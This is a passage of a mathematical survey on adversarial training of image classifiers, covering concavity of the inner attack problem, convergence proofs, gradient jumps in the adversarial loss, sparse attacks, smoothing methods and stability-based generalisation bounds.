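where $D$ is the diameter of the budget and $C$ depends on the depth of the network and the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The part with the exponent $mn+1$ is what remains of an unfinished attack. $L_{xx}$ returns here because it determines how fast gradient ascent converges. The part with $(n-1)^2$ is the price of frozen gradients, and it vanishes at $n=1$, where every attack step has a fresh backward pass. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $L_{xx}$ and $m=5$, raising $n$ from 1 to 10 shrinks the power from 0.53 to 0.005 but raises $(n-1)^2$ from 0 to 81. For a fixed number of backward passes, extra cheap steps should therefore help up to a point and then do harm, and Seidman and colleagues report experiments that support this.

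They note that their smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU networks but allow sigmoid, tanh and ELU activations. ELU, the exponential linear unit, replaces the kink of a ReLU with a smooth bend.

### Is the loss strongly concave inside the budget?

For a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the loss is never $\mu$-strongly concave in the input $x$ over the set of allowed perturbations, for any parameters, any budget $\varepsilon>0$ or any $\mu>0$. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits are an affine function of $x$ on each one. This remains true with max-pooling, and with batch normalisation once its statistics are fixed. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss is convex in $x$ within each region. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the set of allowed perturbations contains a small ball that lies inside one region. Along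 any line segment in that ball, the loss lies on or below its chord, whereas a strongly concave function would lie strictly above the chord between the endpoints.

Smooth activations remove the kinks but do not supply the concavity. The loss of logistic regression has no kinks and is still convex in $x$. There is also an obstacle that applies to every loss that cannot be negative. Take a perturbation $v$ within the budget and apply strong concavity at $x_0$ to both $x_0+v$ and $x_0-v$. The linear terms cancel, and

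$$0 \le f(\theta,x_0+v)+f(\theta,x_0-v) \le 2f(\theta,x_0)-\mu\|v\|_2^2,$$

so $\mu$ is at most $2f(\theta,x_0)/\|v\|_2^2$. For a CIFAR10 image with $\varepsilon=8/255$, the longest allowed $v$ has squared length 3.02, which makes $\mu$ at most about two thirds of the clean loss. One training image with a clean loss of 0.01 pushes $\mu$ below 0.007, and with mixed constants of 2 the smoothness constant $L$ then exceeds 600. Since the same $\mu$ must serve every image, the theorem becomes weaker as training succeeds.

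The many separate local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found point the same way.

Wang and colleagues describe the inner problem as typically non-concave, and they justify assuming strong concavity by its relation to distributionally robust optimisation, citing Sinha and colleagues. Seidman and colleagues correctly add that moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in the Wasserstein distance, but this only shows that a distributional adversary is at least as strong as one with the hard budget. The penalty argument obtains a concave function by subtracting a parabola from $f$, and a hard budget subtracts nothing. A smaller budget does not make the problem more concave, contrary to what Wang and colleagues suggest, because it leaves the curvature at each point unchanged. It does make the attack easier, by making the loss more nearly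 linear over the allowed inputs, but a linear function is not strongly concave.

A weaker condition guarantees a unique worst input under a hard Euclidean budget. At a maximiser $x^*$ on the boundary, the gradient points straight outwards, so $\nabla_xf(\theta,x^*) = \nu(x^*-x_0)$ with $\nu = \|\nabla_xf(\theta,x^*)\|/\varepsilon$. If $\nu>L_{xx}$, then $x^*$ is also the unique maximiser of the penalised objective with $\gamma=\nu$, and no other input within the budget can match its loss. This condition is equivalent to $\varepsilon < \|\nabla_xf(\theta,x^*)\|/L_{xx}$, the same limit on perturbation size as in the penalty method. It becomes harder to meet as training flattens the loss around the data, because the gradient shrinks.

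The penalty method is the sounder of the two because the penalty creates the concavity that convergence requires, and anyone can check for that concavity by computing Hessians at the training inputs. However, the penalty must be large enough. For an ELU network trained on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found the penalised objective strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved the penalty, strong concavity failed for more than 10%, and they describe their method as a heuristic, like others, when the penalty is this small. The convergence theorem also relies on the Euclidean norm. It does not cover a penalty on the squared $\ell_\infty$ distance, because that penalty does not add downward curvature in every direction.

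Without concavity, adversarial training does not always converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat it as a game in which the attacker and the classifier alternate best responses to each other. They prove that this process may fail to converge even for a linear classifier on a simple model of data with robust and non-robust features, although the game has a unique pure equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. Real training takes small gradient steps instead of full best responses, so the result does not transfer directly.

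### Convergence proofs from 2025 and 2026

A proof that requires the attack to find the true maximum must assume something about the inner problem. Building on earlier work on network verification, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst input in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. Recent optimisation papers differ in what they assume. *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization* (2025) keeps the assumption of strong concavity and extends the class of problems to ones with constraints.

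A common relaxation is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm of the inner objective is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the objective and its maximum. Several maximisers may then exist, but every stationary point is one of them. This is closer to what Mądry and colleagues observed, which was many maxima with similar values, though the condition requires the values to be equal. However, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026), which studies the standard method of alternating or simultaneous gradient steps, cites a proof by Mourrat from the same year that conditions of this type do not guarantee that such dynamics converge.

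*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) replaces concavity with conditions on the networks' width and initialisation. Its results include optimisation over the inputs of fixed random networks, whereas adversarial training optimises over the inputs of a network whose weights change as it learns and are no longer random.

Smoothness can also do useful work with no concavity at all. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, replace the attack by a search over $N$ sampled points of the budget. Let $\beta$ be the coverage radius, the largest distance from any allowed input to its nearest sample. Taking the highest loss among the samples misses the true maximum by an amount of order $\beta$. They do better by adding to each sampled loss the gain that a cautious quadratic model predicts,

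$$q(\theta,x) = f(\theta,x)+\max_{x'}\Big(\langle\nabla_xf(\theta,x),\,x'-x\rangle-\frac{\hat L}{2}\|x'-x\|^2\Big),$$

with $x'$ in the budget and $\hat L$ larger than the smoothness constant. By the descent lemma the model never overstates the gain, so $q$ never exceeds the true maximum. Suppose the true worst input lies within $\beta$ of some sample. The model at that sample underestimates the loss at the worst input by at most $\tfrac12(L_{xx}+\hat L)\beta^2$, and the total error is below $\hat L\beta^2$.

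The method of Luo and colleagues then reaches an approximate stationary point of the sampled problem, in a sense suited to functions with kinks. The method scales poorly with dimension, since halving $\beta$ in $d$ dimensions takes about $2^d$ times as many samples, and a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Luo and colleagues tested it on a toy problem and on robust logistic regression with two small data sets. Their version of adversarial training uses one perturbation shared by all inputs.

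In adversarial logistic regression, the inner maximum has a closed form, so training needs no search for the worst perturbation. With labels $y=\pm1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the adversarial loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y\langle\theta,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1))$. The inner problem is convex in $x$, whereas the theorems above assume it is concave. Feng and Paudice nevertheless prove that on robustly separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size drives the adversarial loss to zero at a rate of $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors.

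The hidden constant depends on the data set, and no single rate holds for all data sets. For any $\varepsilon$ below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is still above a positive number that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size. By contrast, ordinary logistic regression with a step size proportional to $T$ has a loss of order $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

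Their construction is a single example. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of its other $16T^4$ coordinates is $1/(4T^2)$, small enough for the adversary to reverse. The example has length $\sqrt5$, so the clean loss has a smoothness constant of at most $5/4$ for every $T$. A robust classifier should use the first coordinate and give the others no weight. Gradient descent keeps overshooting zero in those other weights because the slope of $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$ jumps whenever a weight changes sign. With large steps, the first coordinate contributes at most $4\eta T$ to the margin by step $T$, while the oscillating weights together subtract at least $\eta\varepsilon T^2/2$.

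## Why taking the worst case can destroy smoothness in the parameters

The convergence theorems for a hard budget assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which limits how far the worst input can move when the parameters change. Without this assumption, the worst input can switch from one side of the budget to the other after an arbitrarily small parameter update. The training gradient then jumps, even if the clean loss is smooth in both the parameters and the input.

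### A gradient that jumps

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Chen Liu and colleagues bound the size of the jump with two of the four smoothness constants. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the adversarial loss at an input $x_0$ with budget $\varepsilon$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be worst inputs at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Wherever $\phi$ is differentiable, Danskin's theorem gives its gradient as $\nabla_\theta f$ at the worst input. Changing first the parameters and then the input, one gets

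$$\begin{aligned}
\|\nabla\phi(\theta_1)-\nabla\phi(\theta_2)\| &\le \|\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1,x_1)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2,x_1)\| + \|\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2,x_1)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2,x_2)\|\\
&\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\,\|x_1-x_2\|.
\end{aligned}$$

Both inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart:

$$\|\nabla\phi(\theta_1)-\nabla\phi(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

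Only the first term vanishes as $\theta_2$ approaches $\theta_1$. A function that satisfies such a bound is approximately smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate apart from jumps of at most a fixed size, here $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. The adversarial loss itself cannot jump if $f$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of $\theta$ at every input, because its maximum over inputs then changes by at most $K$ per unit too. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add two more constants to the bound to cover the jumps already present in the clean gradient.

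The logistic loss $f(\theta,x)=\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$ at $x_0=1$ has such a jump. The adversary raises $x$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowers it when $\theta$ is negative, so

$$\phi(\theta) = \log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big).$$

At $\theta=0$ the derivative of $f$ with respect to $\theta$ is $x/2$, so the slope of $\phi$ is $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ just to the left of zero and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ just to the right. The slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when $\varepsilon=0.6$, and from $-0.1$ to 1.1 when $\varepsilon=1.2$.

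The jump equals $\varepsilon$, which matches the bound exactly if $L_{\theta x}$ is measured at $\theta=0$. There the derivative $x/2$ changes by half the change in $x$, so $L_{\theta x}=1/2$ and $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}=\varepsilon$. The global mixed constant of this loss is about 1.1, which makes the bound about 2.2 times the actual jump. The simpler loss $f(\theta,x)=\theta x$ attains the bound with its global constants, $L_{\theta\theta}=0$ and $L_{\theta x}=1$, because the gradient of its adversarial loss $\theta x_0+\varepsilon|\theta|$ jumps by $2\varepsilon$ at $\theta=0$.

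The budget $\varepsilon$ determines whether the kink obstructs training. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ both slopes are positive, so gradient descent coming from the right crosses the kink and keeps reducing the loss on the left. At $\varepsilon=1.2$ the slopes have opposite signs and the kink is the minimum. Everywhere else the gradient is at least 0.1 in absolute value, so gradient descent with a constant step size steps back and forth across zero unless it lands exactly there.

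The minimum moves to $\theta = 0$ because the larger budget includes the input 0, where the loss is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$. The same happens to any linear classifier without a constant offset once the budget includes the all-zero input. All classes receive equal scores there, so no choice of parameters has a lower worst-case loss than setting them all to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget also makes a constant classifier optimal for linear models with several classes.

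### Gradients that need not vanish

The constant term weakens the descent lemma. Write $g=\nabla\phi(\theta)$ and take a gradient step of size $\eta\le1/L_{\theta\theta}$. The same integration as before now gives

$$\phi(\theta-\eta g) \le \phi(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|g\|^2 + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\,\eta\,\|g\|.$$

This inequality guarantees a decrease only while $\|g\|>4\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. Below that length, the step may cross a kink and raise the loss.

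Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about stochastic gradient descent with unbiased gradients of bounded variance and a constant step size of $1/(L_{\theta\theta}\sqrt T)$. For large $T$, they bound the probability that the gradient at a randomly chosen step is longer than $k\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. The printed bound is $4/(k^2-2k+4)$ for $k\ge2$, but the last step of the proof has an algebra mistake. The preceding inequality gives $4/(k-2)^2$, which is below 1 only for $k>4$, matching the threshold above. At $k=10$ the corrected bound is 1/16 instead of 1/21. The proof also replaces the expected length of the noisy gradient with the length of the true gradient, which is accurate only when the noise is small.

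For any fixed length, the bound falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, which recovers the usual convergence to a stationary point. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients do not vanish when $\varepsilon$ is positive. An upper bound on the probability of large gradients cannot prove this alone, because the true probability may be much lower. The logistic example with $\varepsilon=1.2$ does show that gradients can fail to vanish.

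### Gradients and curvature on MNIST and CIFAR10

Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in convolutional networks. They trained LeNet networks on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR10, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, and the parameters stayed near their starting values for longer. But in the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was close to zero in ordinary training and grew with the budget. The same pattern appeared in the first and last 500 updates on MNIST.

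The theorem fits the late gradients but does not explain the small early ones. Those may be small because most initialisation schemes start with parameters near zero, which the linear result suggests may be hard to improve on when the budget is large. Liu and colleagues also saw whole layers die in narrow ReLU networks with large budgets, meaning that every unit in the layer output zero for every training input. Training cannot recover from this because no gradient passes through such a layer.

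They also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to the parameters. These increased with the budget on both data sets. A larger overall loss does not explain the increase, because the average loss at random parameters hardly depended on the budget. On CIFAR10 it went from 2.303 without an adversary to 2.307 at 8/255. However, a Hessian does not capture kinks. The second derivative of $|\theta|$ is zero on both sides of the kink, so these eigenvalues measure only how sharply the loss curves between kinks.

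In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the proposed cause more directly. They moved the parameters a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two ends. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly parallel. Along the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, their similarity dropped sharply and the robust error rose. The worst input therefore changes quickly when the parameters move in directions of high curvature. Either a jump or fast continuous movement of the worst input would explain this result.

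### When the worst input moves continuously

Kanai and colleagues objected in 2021 that an upper bound with a constant term does not prove that the gradient jumps. The term $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ comes from bounding the distance between two worst inputs by $2\varepsilon$, the width of the perturbation budget, but nearby parameters may have nearby worst inputs. If the worst input $x^*(\theta)$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $C$, the adversarial loss is smooth with constant $L_{\theta\theta}+C\,L_{\theta x}$. The result under strong concavity is the case $C=L_{x\theta}/\mu$.

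Kanai and colleagues also say that the earlier analysis ignores how the worst input depends on $\theta$. This is only partly fair. Liu and colleagues do ignore this dependence in their bound, but they explain in the same paper that the non-smooth points are those where the worst input changes abruptly, and their logistic example has such a point.

For a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ and logistic loss, the worst input has a formula. Under an $\ell_2$ budget it is

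$$x^*(\theta) = x_0 - y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}.$$

As $\theta$ changes, this point moves on a sphere at a rate of at most $\varepsilon/\|\theta\|_2$. The adversarial loss is therefore smooth with constant $L_{\theta\theta}+\varepsilon L_{\theta x}/r$ on any set of parameters with $\|\theta\|_2\ge r$, and its only kink is at the origin. The loss there is $\log2$ for every budget, so gradient descent never reaches the origin if it starts with a loss below $\log2$ and lowers the loss at every step.

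Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst input is $x_0-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, a corner of a cube. This input doesn't change while every coordinate of $\theta$ keeps its sign, so within such a region the adversarial loss has the same smoothness constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ as the clean loss. When one coordinate of $\theta$ changes sign, the corresponding coordinate of the input jumps by $2\varepsilon$. The loss now has kinks along one hyperplane for each input coordinate, or 3,072 hyperplanes for CIFAR10 images, instead of at a single point.

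Training may also move the weights towards these hyperplanes. Kanai and colleagues give an example with two features in which the label depends only on the first. The second feature helps only the adversary, so the best weight for it is zero, where the loss has a kink. The data sets that Feng and Paudice constructed to make training slow rely on the same effect.

For networks, the worst input has no formula, and Kanai and colleagues use the implicit function theorem instead. Suppose the worst input lies strictly inside the budget. The input gradient is then zero, and it must remain zero as the parameters and the worst input change together. Differentiating $\nabla_xf(\theta,x^*(\theta))=0$ with respect to $\theta$ gives

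$$\nabla^2_{xx}f\;\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{x\theta}f = 0.$$

If every eigenvalue of $\nabla^2_{xx}f$ at the worst input is at most $-c$, the worst input moves at a rate of at most $L_{\theta x}/c$ as $\theta$ changes. The adversarial loss is then smooth near $\theta$ with constant $L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}^2/c$. This is the same constant as in the strongly concave case, but here the loss needs to curve downward only around the worst input, not across the whole budget.

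Kanai and colleagues illustrate the inside case with a model that applies the swish function to $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ before the logistic loss. Swish has its minimum at an input between $-2$ and $-1$, and an adversary that can reach it gains nothing by going further. For parameters that put the minimum within reach, the adversarial loss is constant at about 0.84, and therefore smooth, even under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The lemma does not strictly apply, since the worst inputs form a line along which the loss has no curvature.

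A worst input on the edge of an $\ell_2$ budget can also move continuously as the parameters change. The same argument works with the Lagrange function, which adds the constraint to the loss. The constant $c$ is now a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix that combines the curvature of the loss with the shape of the sphere. The proof does not extend to $\ell_\infty$, whose norm is not twice differentiable, but the loss can still be smooth in that case. If the worst input is at a corner of the cube and every coordinate of the input gradient points strictly outwards, a small parameter change leaves it at that corner, just as in the linear model.

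These results are local, and Kanai and colleagues list several limits. A network's loss can have many local maxima in the input, and the attack may switch from one to another between updates, which causes a jump even under an $\ell_2$ budget. The curvature condition can also fail as the parameters change. Finally, practitioners use PGD and do not know the true worst input. Kanai and colleagues conjecture that $\ell_\infty$ PGD makes the gradient discontinuous, which is plausible because each PGD step uses the sign function, which is discontinuous. They attribute the discontinuity to the projection instead, but the projection is continuous, since clipping numbers to an interval never increases the distance between them. They conclude, in agreement with the other paper, that adversarial training meets kinks more often than ordinary training does, especially under $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

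### Flat in the input, sharp in the parameters

Many defences flatten the loss as a function of the input, so that a perturbation changes it less. Flattening reduces the curvature $c$, which increases the smoothness constant in the parameters, $L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}^2/c$. Kanai and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

A quadratic loss makes the mechanism visible. Take $f(\theta,x)=\tfrac12\theta^2+\theta x-\tfrac c2x^2$ with $x_0=0$. The worst input is $\theta/c$ while $|\theta|\le c\varepsilon$, and beyond that it stays at the edge, at $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The adversarial loss is

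$$\phi(\theta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac1c\big)\theta^2 & \text{if } |\theta|\le c\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \tfrac12\theta^2+\varepsilon|\theta|-\tfrac c2\varepsilon^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $\varepsilon=0.5$. With $c=1$, the smoothness constant is 2, and the worst input moves from one end of the budget to the other as $\theta$ goes from $-0.5$ to 0.5. With $c=0.1$, the constant is 11, and the same move happens between $-0.05$ and 0.05. In both cases the move adds $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}=1$ to the change in the gradient. Lowering $c$ squeezes this change into a shorter interval of $\theta$, and at $c=0$ it becomes a jump. A smooth adversarial loss with a very large constant is therefore hard to distinguish from a kinked one, and a training step longer than the interval cannot benefit from the smoothness.

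The argument relies on $L_{\theta x}$ staying fixed while $c$ falls. If a defence instead multiplies all the $x$-dependent terms of the loss by some $s<1$, then $c$ is multiplied by $s$ and $L_{\theta x}^2$ by $s^2$, so $L_{\theta x}^2/c$ gets smaller. Flattening the loss in $x$ worsens the bound on smoothness in the parameters only if $c$ falls by a larger factor than $L_{\theta x}^2$, and the bound alone does not determine whether this happens in a trained network.

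### Smoothing the loss during training

If kinks slow training down, one can try to smooth them out. Kanai and colleagues apply EntropySGD, an existing optimiser that averages over nearby parameters. In place of the average adversarial loss $\Phi$ it minimises

$$-F(\theta) = -\log\int\exp\Big(-\Phi(\theta')-\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\Big)\,d\theta',$$

where $\kappa$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. They prove that this function is smooth on bounded sets of parameters even if $\Phi$ is not, provided that $\Phi$ is never negative. Its Hessian is $\kappa I-\kappa^2\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\theta'$ under the probability density proportional to the integrand. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the upward curvature never exceeds $\kappa$. The descent lemma needs only a limit on upward curvature, so it holds with $\kappa$ in place of the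 smoothness constant. In practice EntropySGD estimates the average from 20 or 30 noisy gradient steps, whereas the theorem concerns the exact integral.

The table gives the average percentage, over three training runs, of CIFAR10 test images that networks classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Training used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is a rival method that flattens the loss by training at the worst parameters in a small neighbourhood.

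| Network | Plain adversarial training | EntropySGD | AWP | AWP and EntropySGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 |

EntropySGD adds between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but it is not clear that smoother optimisation caused these gains. With plain adversarial training, EntropySGD lowered robust accuracy on the training data while raising it on the test data, so it may have helped mainly by reducing overfitting. On CIFAR100, a similar data set with 100 classes, it added one point to plain adversarial training against PGD and nothing to AWP.

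Because the jump is proportional to the budget $\varepsilon$, Liu and colleagues start training with a budget of zero and raise it gradually to the target. On MNIST with a target budget of 0.4, this made training work over a wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR10, raising the budget linearly cut the robust error of a ResNet18 from 57.3% to 55.7% against a version of PGD that adapts its own step size. Restarting the schedule twice and combining the three resulting networks brought the error down to 49.7%. Most of this improvement came from combining networks, because three networks trained with a constant budget already reached 50.3% when combined.

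### Sparse attacks

The constant term depends on how far apart two worst inputs can be. This distance is especially large for sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but can change them completely. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) study this case in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. A common training budget on CIFAR10 is 120 pixels, or 360 coordinates. Two sparse perturbations can change entirely different pixels, so their Euclidean distance can reach $\sqrt{720}$, about 26.8, when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The corresponding distance is 3.5 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 1 for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

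Their bound on the jump has two parts. The first is $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance between the two perturbations, as in the earlier bound. The second is four times the Lipschitz constant of the class scores with respect to $\theta$. The second part remains when the budget is zero and the loss is smooth under their assumptions, so it comes from a loose step in the proof, not from the attack.

Zhong and colleagues found larger Hessian eigenvalues for sparse attacks than for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel. The distance between perturbations does not fully explain this, because two one-pixel perturbations differ by at most $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4, which is less than the 3.5 that the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. The four networks were also trained with different methods, which could account for part of the difference.

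The practical problem is the computation that multi-step attacks require. On CIFAR10, training against a 20-step sparse attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy when a strong combination of sparse attacks could change 20 pixels, while training against a one-step attack gave 0.0%. One network trained against a one-step attack classified 90% of the images correctly after that attack but only 78% of the unmodified images, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhong and colleagues attribute this failure to one-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels, and argue that the loss's lack of smoothness makes it worse.

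They propose two ways to smooth the loss. One replaces the fixed label with a set of probabilities, called a soft label, which lowers their bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The other trains on a weighted average of the clean and adversarial losses, which shrinks the jump because only the adversarial loss has one. Together with random noise on the training images, these methods raised robust accuracy under one-step training to 63.0%. A 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5%, but took more than five hours to train instead of 50 minutes.

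The results for each method alone do not match the theory well. The weighted average, which reduces the jump, gave only 2.6%. Soft labels gave 29.3%, although in the analysis they leave the bound on the jump unchanged. Soft labels counteract overfitting in other settings, which may be why they work here.

### Convergence proofs that keep the constant term

In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) obtain a convergence theorem without removing the jumps. They accept a gradient that is only "affine Lipschitz", their term for a Lipschitz bound with an added constant of order $\varepsilon$. They study a group of agents, each with its own data and its own attack. Every agent takes gradient steps on perturbed inputs and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours.

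When the loss is strongly convex in $\theta$, the jump does little harm. The reason is easiest to see for a single agent with exact attacks and no gradient noise. Let $\nu$ be the strong convexity constant, $\theta^*$ the minimiser of $\phi$ and $J=2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ the largest jump. Strong convexity gives $\langle g,\theta-\theta^*\rangle\ge\nu\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$, and the bound on the gradient gives $\|g\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta-\theta^*\|+J$. Expanding the square after one step,

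$$\|\theta-\eta g-\theta^*\|^2 \le \big(1-2\eta\nu+2\eta^2L_{\theta\theta}^2\big)\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2+2\eta^2J^2.$$

Each step makes progress proportional to $\eta$, while the jump adds an error proportional to $\eta^2$. For small $\eta$, the squared distance to the minimiser therefore settles at or below roughly $\eta J^2/\nu$, and reducing the step size makes this bound as small as desired.

Cao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the whole group. If the worst inputs are unique and found exactly, the expected squared distance to the minimiser falls exponentially to a level of order $\eta$. An approximate attack adds an error of order $\varepsilon$ because it biases the gradient at every step, and smaller steps do not remove this bias. If the loss is only convex, but the worst inputs are still unique and found exactly, the average excess loss after $T$ steps is of order $1/(\eta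 T)+\eta$.

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, but a related property survives. If $f$ is smooth in $\theta$, adding $\tfrac12L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The kinks of $\phi$ therefore look like the kink of $|\theta|$ and never like that of $-|\theta|$. This makes it possible to measure progress with the Moreau envelope,

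$$\phi_\lambda(\theta)=\min_z\Big\{\phi(z)+\frac1{2\lambda}\|\theta-z\|^2\Big\},\qquad \lambda<\frac1{L_{\theta\theta}},$$

which is differentiable even where $\phi$ is not. If its gradient is small at $\theta$, then $\theta$ lies close to a point that is nearly stationary for $\phi$, in a sense that allows for kinks. Gradient descent on $|\theta|$ that alternates between $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$ always sees a gradient of length 1, but the gradient of the envelope has length only $\eta/(2\lambda)$. The large gradients that Liu and colleagues measured late in training are therefore compatible with parameters that lie very close to a minimum.

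For non-convex losses with bounded gradients, Cao and colleagues show that the average squared gradient of the envelope is of order $1/(\eta T)+\eta+\varepsilon^2$. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the first two terms shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. This is the same rate as under strong concavity, but the proof does not require concavity in the input. The term $\varepsilon^2$ comes from the inexact attack and disappears if the attack always finds the worst input. With an inexact attack the guarantee is weak, because training with no attack satisfies a bound of the same form. This follows because the gradient at the clean input differs from the gradient at the worst input by at most $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$.

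## What smoothness says about robustness on unseen data

The convergence theorems concern the adversarial loss on the training data. On new data, adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which further training past a certain point keeps lowering the adversarial loss on the training inputs but raises it on test inputs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs, or passes through the data. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the network misclassified 43.2% of the test images shortly after the first cut and 51.4% by the end of training.

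Ordinary training rarely overfits this badly. One proposed explanation is that the kinks in the adversarial loss make the trained network depend too strongly on individual training examples.

### Uniform stability

Let $A(S)$ be the parameters that training produces from a data set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $S'$ be the same data set with one example replaced. As before, $\phi(\theta,x)$ is the adversarial loss. Training is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if

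$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(A(S),x)-\phi(A(S'),x)\big]\le s$$

for every such pair of data sets and every input $x$. The expectation is over the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples.

This constant also bounds the generalisation gap, the expected difference between test loss and training loss. Suppose a new network is trained with an extra example $x'$ in place of the training example $x_i$. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the original network's expected loss on $x_i$ equals the new network's expected loss on $x'$. The gap is therefore the expected difference between the two networks' losses on $x'$, which is at most $s$ because their training sets differ in only one example. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives a version, due to Feldman and Vondrak, that holds with high probability and not only on average. It notes that stability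 concerns only the parameters that training selects, whereas older methods bound the gap for all possible parameters at once.

If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit change in $\theta$, the gap is at most $K$ times the expected distance between $A(S)$ and $A(S')$. It remains to bound how far apart two training runs can end up.

### How far two runs drift apart

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) solved this problem for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth loss in *Train faster, generalize better*. Both runs start at the same parameters and process examples in the same order. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their parameters after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ the step size.

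With probability $1/n$, a step uses the replaced example. Each run then moves by at most $\eta K$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta K$. Otherwise both runs use the same example $x$, and smoothness limits the growth:

$$\big\|\theta_1-\eta\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1,x)-\theta_2+\eta\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2,x)\big\| \le (1+\eta L_{\theta\theta})\,\delta_t.$$

Runs that are still identical stay identical after a step on a shared example. If the loss is also convex in $\theta$ and $\eta\le 2/L_{\theta\theta}$, a step on a shared example cannot increase the distance between the runs. Only the replaced example then separates them, by $2\eta K/n$ per step on average, and after $T$ steps the gap is at most $2\eta K^2T/n$.

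For a non-convex loss, the factor $1+\eta L_{\theta\theta}$ compounds, and with a constant step size the bound grows exponentially in $T$. The proof therefore uses step sizes that shrink like $c/t$, which gives a bound of order $T^q/n$ with $q$ below 1. In both cases the gap vanishes as $n$ grows with $T$ fixed.

### The extra drift in adversarial training

If the loss is strongly concave in the input, the adversarial loss is smooth and the same argument applies with a larger smoothness constant. Without strong concavity, the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump by up to $J=2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$, and two almost identical runs can separate on a shared example. In the logistic example with $\varepsilon=1.2$, two runs that start just on either side of the kink are $1.2\eta$ apart after one step.

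*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* puts this jump into the recursion. A shared example now adds up to $\eta J$ to the distance, in addition to any growth in the smooth case. For adversarial losses that are convex in $\theta$, and step sizes of at most $1/L_{\theta\theta}$, the result is

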